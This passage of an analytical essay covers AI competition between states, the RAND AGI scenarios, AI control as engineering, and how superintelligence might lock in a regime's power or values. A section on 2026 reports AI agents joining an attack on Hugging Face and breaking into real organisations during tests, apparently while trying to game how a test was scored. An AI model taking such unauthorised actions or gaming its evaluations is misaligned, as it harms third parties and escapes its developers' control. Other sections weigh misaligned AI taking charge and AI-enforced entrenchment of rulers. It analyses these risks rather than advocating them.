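Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. This is a reasonable argument for being ahead, since a leader would certainly have more freedom to slow down than a follower. But the leader would have to use that freedom, and a government that thinks a few months could decide everything will be reluctant to give any of them up. Rendall and colleagues also think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

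They are more hopeful about countries sharing alignment research. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government that discovered how to align one would have reason to tell the others. Sharing would work best for safety methods that do not also make a rival's AI much more capable, but many safety methods might have that effect.

### What happened in 2026

AI agents took serious unauthorised actions in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents when some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

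These incidents confirm that AI agents can break rules together, and they show that a developer may not know what its systems are doing. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. During those four days, OpenAI legally owned the agents and controlled the computers running them, but it hardly controlled what the agents did.

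The incidents make it harder to believe that developers already know how to control powerful AI, but they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. They do not show that the agents were seeking lasting power or had turned against people. The companies were testing the agents on hacking, so breaking into a computer was close to their assigned task. People were also able to investigate afterwards and strengthen the controls. We cannot infer from the incidents how often such things happen, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed.

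### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI with methods they already use for other dangerous or unreliable systems. Engineers can give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor it, and install switches that stop it when something goes wrong. Organisations can test it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. On this view, a system with strange goals would usually reveal its faults long before anyone let it control an army or a power grid.

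Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that making the model safe is enough. When someone asks a model to help write a persuasive email, the request may not show whether the email is for an advertisement or a fraud. They want most defences to be outside the model, such as email filters and bank checks, which can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

Companies often have commercial reasons to keep control of their AI too, because customers avoid products that behave unpredictably. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and the company sold its self-driving business in 2020. The commercial pressure is weaker when a company uses AI internally, because customers don't see the failures.

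The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. The agents got out partly because of mistakes in isolating and monitoring them, and security engineers know a lot about preventing such mistakes. But OpenAI and Anthropic employ many specialists and had strong reasons to contain their agents. If they cannot reliably contain today's agents, ordinary engineering will need to improve a lot before it can contain much more capable ones.

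The engineering approach works best when people can survive failures and learn from them. Aircraft became very safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. The approach would work much less well for a system that could hide its faults during tests and do irreversible harm the first time it had the chance. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect any system to become that powerful while people keep sensible limits on it, so the disagreement is about how much power intelligence alone can bring and how long people would keep those limits in place.

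### One developer or many

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures that differ in who gains from AGI and in whether one developer leads or several are closely matched.

| Result | Several developers are close together | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
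| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the first scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. It helps attackers and defenders about equally, so no country gains a sudden military advantage. The United States still comes out ahead because its companies and government agencies adopt AGI quickly and it works with its allies to restrict rivals' access to chips. Pavel and colleagues recognise that this depends on an uncertain assumption, since a country that copied the leader quickly might get most of the same benefits.

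When one developer leads, the outcome depends more on who that developer is. The United States could regain the kind of predominance it had in the 1990s, or China could gain a similar advantage. If many groups develop superintelligence, that could lead governments to cooperate, or it could strengthen groups outside any government's control and weaken both great powers.

Governments can influence how concentrated AI development is. Restrictions on chips, limits on who may develop AI, and a need for enormous computing power all tend to concentrate it. A cheaper training method or a developer's decision to release its model could spread it again. A policy that concentrates AI to help the United States would therefore also make it worse to be wrong about who will lead.

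A country faces a similar trade-off between one national project and several. A single project would avoid the 41 percent risk in the example with five careless developers, because only one decision could go wrong. But if that project failed, no comparable system would be available to contain the damage, and anyone who took over the project would control the best AI in the country. Several projects could check one another, unless they raced so hard that all of them neglected safety.

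Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people and chose scenarios with large effects over the most likely ones, so the scenarios are not forecasts. They also measure gains and losses mainly by country, which leaves much of the question of control unanswered. In the scenario The New '90s, for example, the United States would gain whether Congress, the president or the head of one company gave the orders.

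## Could whoever controlled it fix the long-run future?

A government, company or machine that used superintelligence to dominate the world would still have to stay in power. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about ten years, but after he died in 323 BC his generals fought over his conquests and broke them up. The winner would fix the long-run future only if its rule, or at least its values, survived everything that ended earlier empires.

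### Why earlier regimes ended

Alexander's empire broke up because he died and his successors disagreed. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes several other ways regimes lose control. Foreign enemies may destroy them. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, but the Allies destroyed it after 12. Soldiers or subjects may rebel. New technology may spread rival ideas, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Outsiders can also force a change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

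Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because dictators usually lose power for other reasons before they die of old age, but when a regime survives its leader's death, as China's did after Mao died in 1976, its policies can change completely.

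World domination would remove foreign rivals, but the regime could still collapse from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of Old World history in which 30 percent of states, including all the largest empires, collapsed for internal reasons, and neighbours annexed the rest.

### How long control would last

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of losing control every year. The probability that it survives for T years is then

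P = e^(−hT)

Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fit this pattern, with an average of about 220 years. That makes h about 0.46 percent a year.

| Annual chance of losing control | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 percent (ancient empires) | 63% | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
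| 0.01 percent | 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending in any given year (h) would have to be about one in 1.4 million, more than 6,000 times lower than that of the ancient empires.

The formula treats h as constant, but h may change. Resilience reports on a study with more data, in which the risk of a state ending rose for its first two centuries and then stayed high. A regime whose risk followed this pattern would do worse than the table suggests, while one that kept improving its defences would do better.

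Removing one cause of collapse would not be enough either. If four causes contributed equally to the 0.46 percent and AI eliminated three, h would still be 0.115 percent, and the regime would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting 1,000 years.

A ruler's values or institutions can last much longer than the ruler. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE had a half-life of ten years, so the chance of a reign ending in a given year (h) was about 7 percent. Yet the office of emperor survived for more than 2,000 years, through civil wars and foreign conquest.

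### What AI could change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all of these causes, even if it were no more intelligent than people. They don't claim that anyone is likely to use it this way.

Rulers would first have to record what they wanted. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about problems they never imagined. An AI could spend years discussing such problems with the founders, and later rulers could ask it for a judgment. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into software, copies of the founders could answer directly.

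The ruler would also need loyal soldiers, police and officials, and machines could do all these jobs. This would require solving the alignment problem, though perhaps an easier version than AI companies face today. A company has to make AI that is both safe and competitive, whereas a ruler who dominated the world could ban rival systems and use slow, expensive ones they understood well. If nobody solves even this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

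Even loyal AI systems have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. The ruler could regularly reset them to an earlier version it had tested. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each and compare their answers.

Finally, the ruler would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could keep copies of its AI, and of everything needed to rebuild, in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy them all. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with about as much computing power as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot.

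| What ended earlier regimes | What AI might provide | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers died | Minds that do not age, with many copies | Every copy may have the same flaw |
| Successors disagreed | An AI that remembers what the founders wanted | The founders may have been unclear or disagreed |
| Soldiers or subjects rebelled | Automated forces and surveillance | The AI may not be loyal |
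| Rivals grew stronger | A world government, or defences that nobody can break | Somebody has to create these first |
| Circumstances changed | Better forecasts, or a ban on new technology | Some events are impossible to foresee |

### Copying values for a billion years

The storage claim is the easiest to check. The economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra space a computer would need to keep data intact for a billion years, and Finnveden worked out an answer in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*.

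At a typical error rate for computer memory, a bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 0.4 percent chance of staying correct for a billion years. Suppose the computer stores each bit five times and once a day resets all five copies to whatever the majority says. An error then becomes permanent only if three of the five flip on the same day, and a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving the billion years without a mistake. Keeping five such stores in different places would protect the data from fires and earthquakes. The whole system would need 25 times the original storage space, plus electricity and new hardware for a billion years.

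Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96 percent of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few files need this much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

The calculation shows that random damage to data need not be a problem, but it relies on errors being independent. A mistake in the AI's reasoning would be present in every copy from the start, so majority voting among the copies could not correct it.

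### Entrenching power in stages

A ruler would not need all this technology at first. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the government had a 5 percent chance of failing in each of these stages, it would have a 42 percent chance of getting through seventeen of them, which would last about 1.3 million years in total. If it instead faced a 5 percent risk every decade, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But keeping the risk at 5 percent per stage would be very difficult, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. In the seventeenth stage, the government's yearly risk of failing would have to be about 65,000 times lower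 than in the first.

We can't learn from history whether such low risks are achievable, because no government has lasted long enough. This uncertainty makes permanence harder to dismiss. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the lowest achievable h is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is one in ten million. The probability of lasting a million years is then about 9 percent, almost all of it from the less likely case. Someone who thinks lock-in is practically impossible has to be very confident that no regime could become that secure.

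### Early choices that last without a single ruler

Path dependence means that where a process ends up depends on what happened early on. Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, is a strong form of path dependence. A feature of the future becomes locked in when the range of likely outcomes shrinks sharply, even if society keeps changing afterwards. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world. Either country's government might change beyond recognition, but which one came to dominate could still affect everything that followed.

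He describes several ways this could happen without one permanent ruler. A country could write a constitution and have AI systems enforce it. The AI would run the police and army, or at least settle disputes about what the constitution allowed, and would prevent anyone from building forces that did not obey it. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would keep to it. That would require much better ways of inspecting an AI's goals than anyone has today.

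People might also make their own values permanent. Parents could choose what their biological or artificial descendants want, and believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would change their beliefs. If people also stopped dying, one generation's views could remain influential indefinitely, and a society might stop changing without anyone forcing it to.

If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them forever. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. In the nearer term, access to space depends on rockets. A Forethought podcast discusses whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space, given that SpaceX might provide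 about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

If defence became much easier than attack everywhere, several great powers could each keep what they had, and the balance between them might never change. Superintelligence would then both preserve a balance of power and settle the long-run future. But strong defences have not lasted in the past. Constantinople's land walls protected the city for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon broke them in 1453. MacAskill thinks the balance could become permanent only if defence still had the advantage after people had invented every important technology, and nobody knows whether it would.

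He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking over. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends on AGI arriving soon, but it doesn't require anyone to rule the world.

### Would the values really stay the same?

MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means. But in 1791 Hamilton said the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison said it did not. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating one. A perfect record of the two men's minds would have preserved their disagreement, and the answer would also have depended on when Madison's mind was recorded.

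A ruler could avoid some of this by storing one mind or specifying how to settle disagreements. That would make the decisions more consistent, but they might still differ from what the founders would have wanted if they had understood the new situation.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, raises a more serious problem in the same discussion. Suppose a civilisation's permanent goal is to create as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the AI systems share the flaw that makes it convincing. They would then fill the universe with something worthless while believing they were still following their original goal.

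Finnveden replied that a civilisation that wanted to get things right could have many people and AI systems check each argument under different conditions. One that cared only about stability could ban all its AI systems from doing anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, though he thought this would be a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could reliably filter out the dangerous arguments, because new technology often raises philosophical questions. The ban might keep the regime in power, but it would also prevent it from discovering that it had misunderstood its own values.

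The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), argues that living forever does not keep values stable. Cities, companies and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Software doesn't age, yet it gradually stops working properly, usually because the machines and programs around it change. A ruler who controlled the whole world could slow those changes, and could also keep restoring the original AI, which nobody can do with a city. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate drift in its values by such methods, but they say they cannot rule out every source of it. They are most confident of this for a civilisation that stays on Earth and gives up economic growth and new technology.

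Separated copies might also come to disagree. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a copy on one side could wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other. The copies would meet different problems and might interpret their goals differently. The founders could give all the copies the same procedure for resolving disputes, or settle only a few nearby stars so that the copies could stay in touch. Either would help, but the procedure would have to work for disputes the founders never expected.

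### Unforeseen events

Natural disasters are a useful benchmark for how secure a regime would have to be. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk that they would destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years if nothing else threatened it. An AI civilisation could be much tougher, because it would not catch human diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

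Alien civilisations could be more dangerous. Hanson expects that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with them in roughly a billion years, though his estimate depends on assumptions about how common they are. Even if he is right, a regime that lasted a billion years would have decided the long-run future for any practical purpose.

Political obstacles would come much sooner. The philosopher Eric Schliesser points out that the paper by Finnveden and his co-authors assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the permanent institution. He calls it utopian to expect the great powers to choose world peace while climate change puts them under growing stress (Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). This is a good reason to doubt that they will create the institution voluntarily. This objection is weaker if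 one country can dominate the others without their consent, but whether one can is a separate question.

### Would the winner want to keep control forever?

A ruler who could make their power permanent might decide not to. The Roman dictator Sulla gave up his office in about 79 BC after killing many of his enemies, and George Washington left the presidency in 1797 when he could probably have stayed. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or think carefully about what to do with it. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not alter if they changed their mind.

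But a ruler could do a lot to entrench its power without choosing to keep it forever. During an intelligence explosion, a government might use surveillance and AI police to prevent terrorism or a coup, and then find that the same system could keep it in power for centuries with little extra effort. Its leaders would also fear giving up power if somebody worse might take it.

Later rulers would have to show the same restraint. If each new ruler had a 5 percent chance of making their power permanent, the chance that one of the first 50 would do so is 92 percent. The survival formula therefore applies to open societies too, since even a small annual risk of lock-in adds up. Lock-in is still not inevitable, because people could reduce the risk over time, for example by preventing any one person from controlling the necessary AI.

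### Long-run influence with an ordinary technology

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, nobody will soon have a fully automated army or the power to prevent all competition. AI might still help a government last longer. Cutting h, the yearly chance that a regime ends, from 0.46 to 0.2 percent would raise its average life from about 220 years to 500. That would matter enormously to the people living under the regime, but it would not make the regime permanent.

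Early decisions could also have lasting effects in more familiar ways. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan's power grid is still divided between the two frequencies, so when the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only a little electricity. Early choices about AI standards, or about who is liable when AI causes harm, might last as long, because many people would have built things that depended on them.

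Institutions can last for similar reasons. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 created inspectors to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills, and Britain still has factory inspectors, although Parliament has rewritten the rules many times. The five countries that gained a veto on the UN Security Council in 1945 have kept it for more than 80 years. This would be very hard to change because any of the five can block an amendment, but states could still leave the UN or create an alternative.

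Early leaders in AI could therefore have great influence without controlling what later generations did with it. Schliesser adds that new technology does not always make values more uniform. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also let people express many more ideas. AI could do both, and he thinks the result would depend partly on institutions that keep empires from forming and protect cultural diversity.

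### Would it be wrong to fix the future?

Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what becomes fixed and who decides. MacAskill worries most about dictators, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be cruel or psychopathic. Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values come from conquest, and thinks this should put people off trying to lock in values at all. He also asks who gave MacAskill and his allies the authority to make laws for all of humanity.

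Good intentions would not be enough to secure a good future. In 1700 many governments accepted slavery, and a machine that enforced their values perfectly would have preserved it. We probably have moral blind spots too. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them.

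A ruler that could design its subjects could also make them love the regime, and so would not need secret police. Their consent would then no longer be evidence that the regime was good.

However, a completely open future leaves someone free to lock in something terrible later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to protect basic human rights permanently, or to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. An institution could also be stable against all changes except those people make through voting or moral debate.

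Germany has tried a limited version of this. Its 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Germans can still replace the whole constitution, and that option is part of the arrangement's appeal. They would lose it if an AI enforced the ban against everyone.

MacAskill wants humanity to spend a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could itself freeze the world's values. He also doubts that careful discussion has caused much of the moral change in the past. If he is right about that, leaving values open might not improve them. But it would at least let later generations correct mistakes they recognised, which a permanent regime might never allow.
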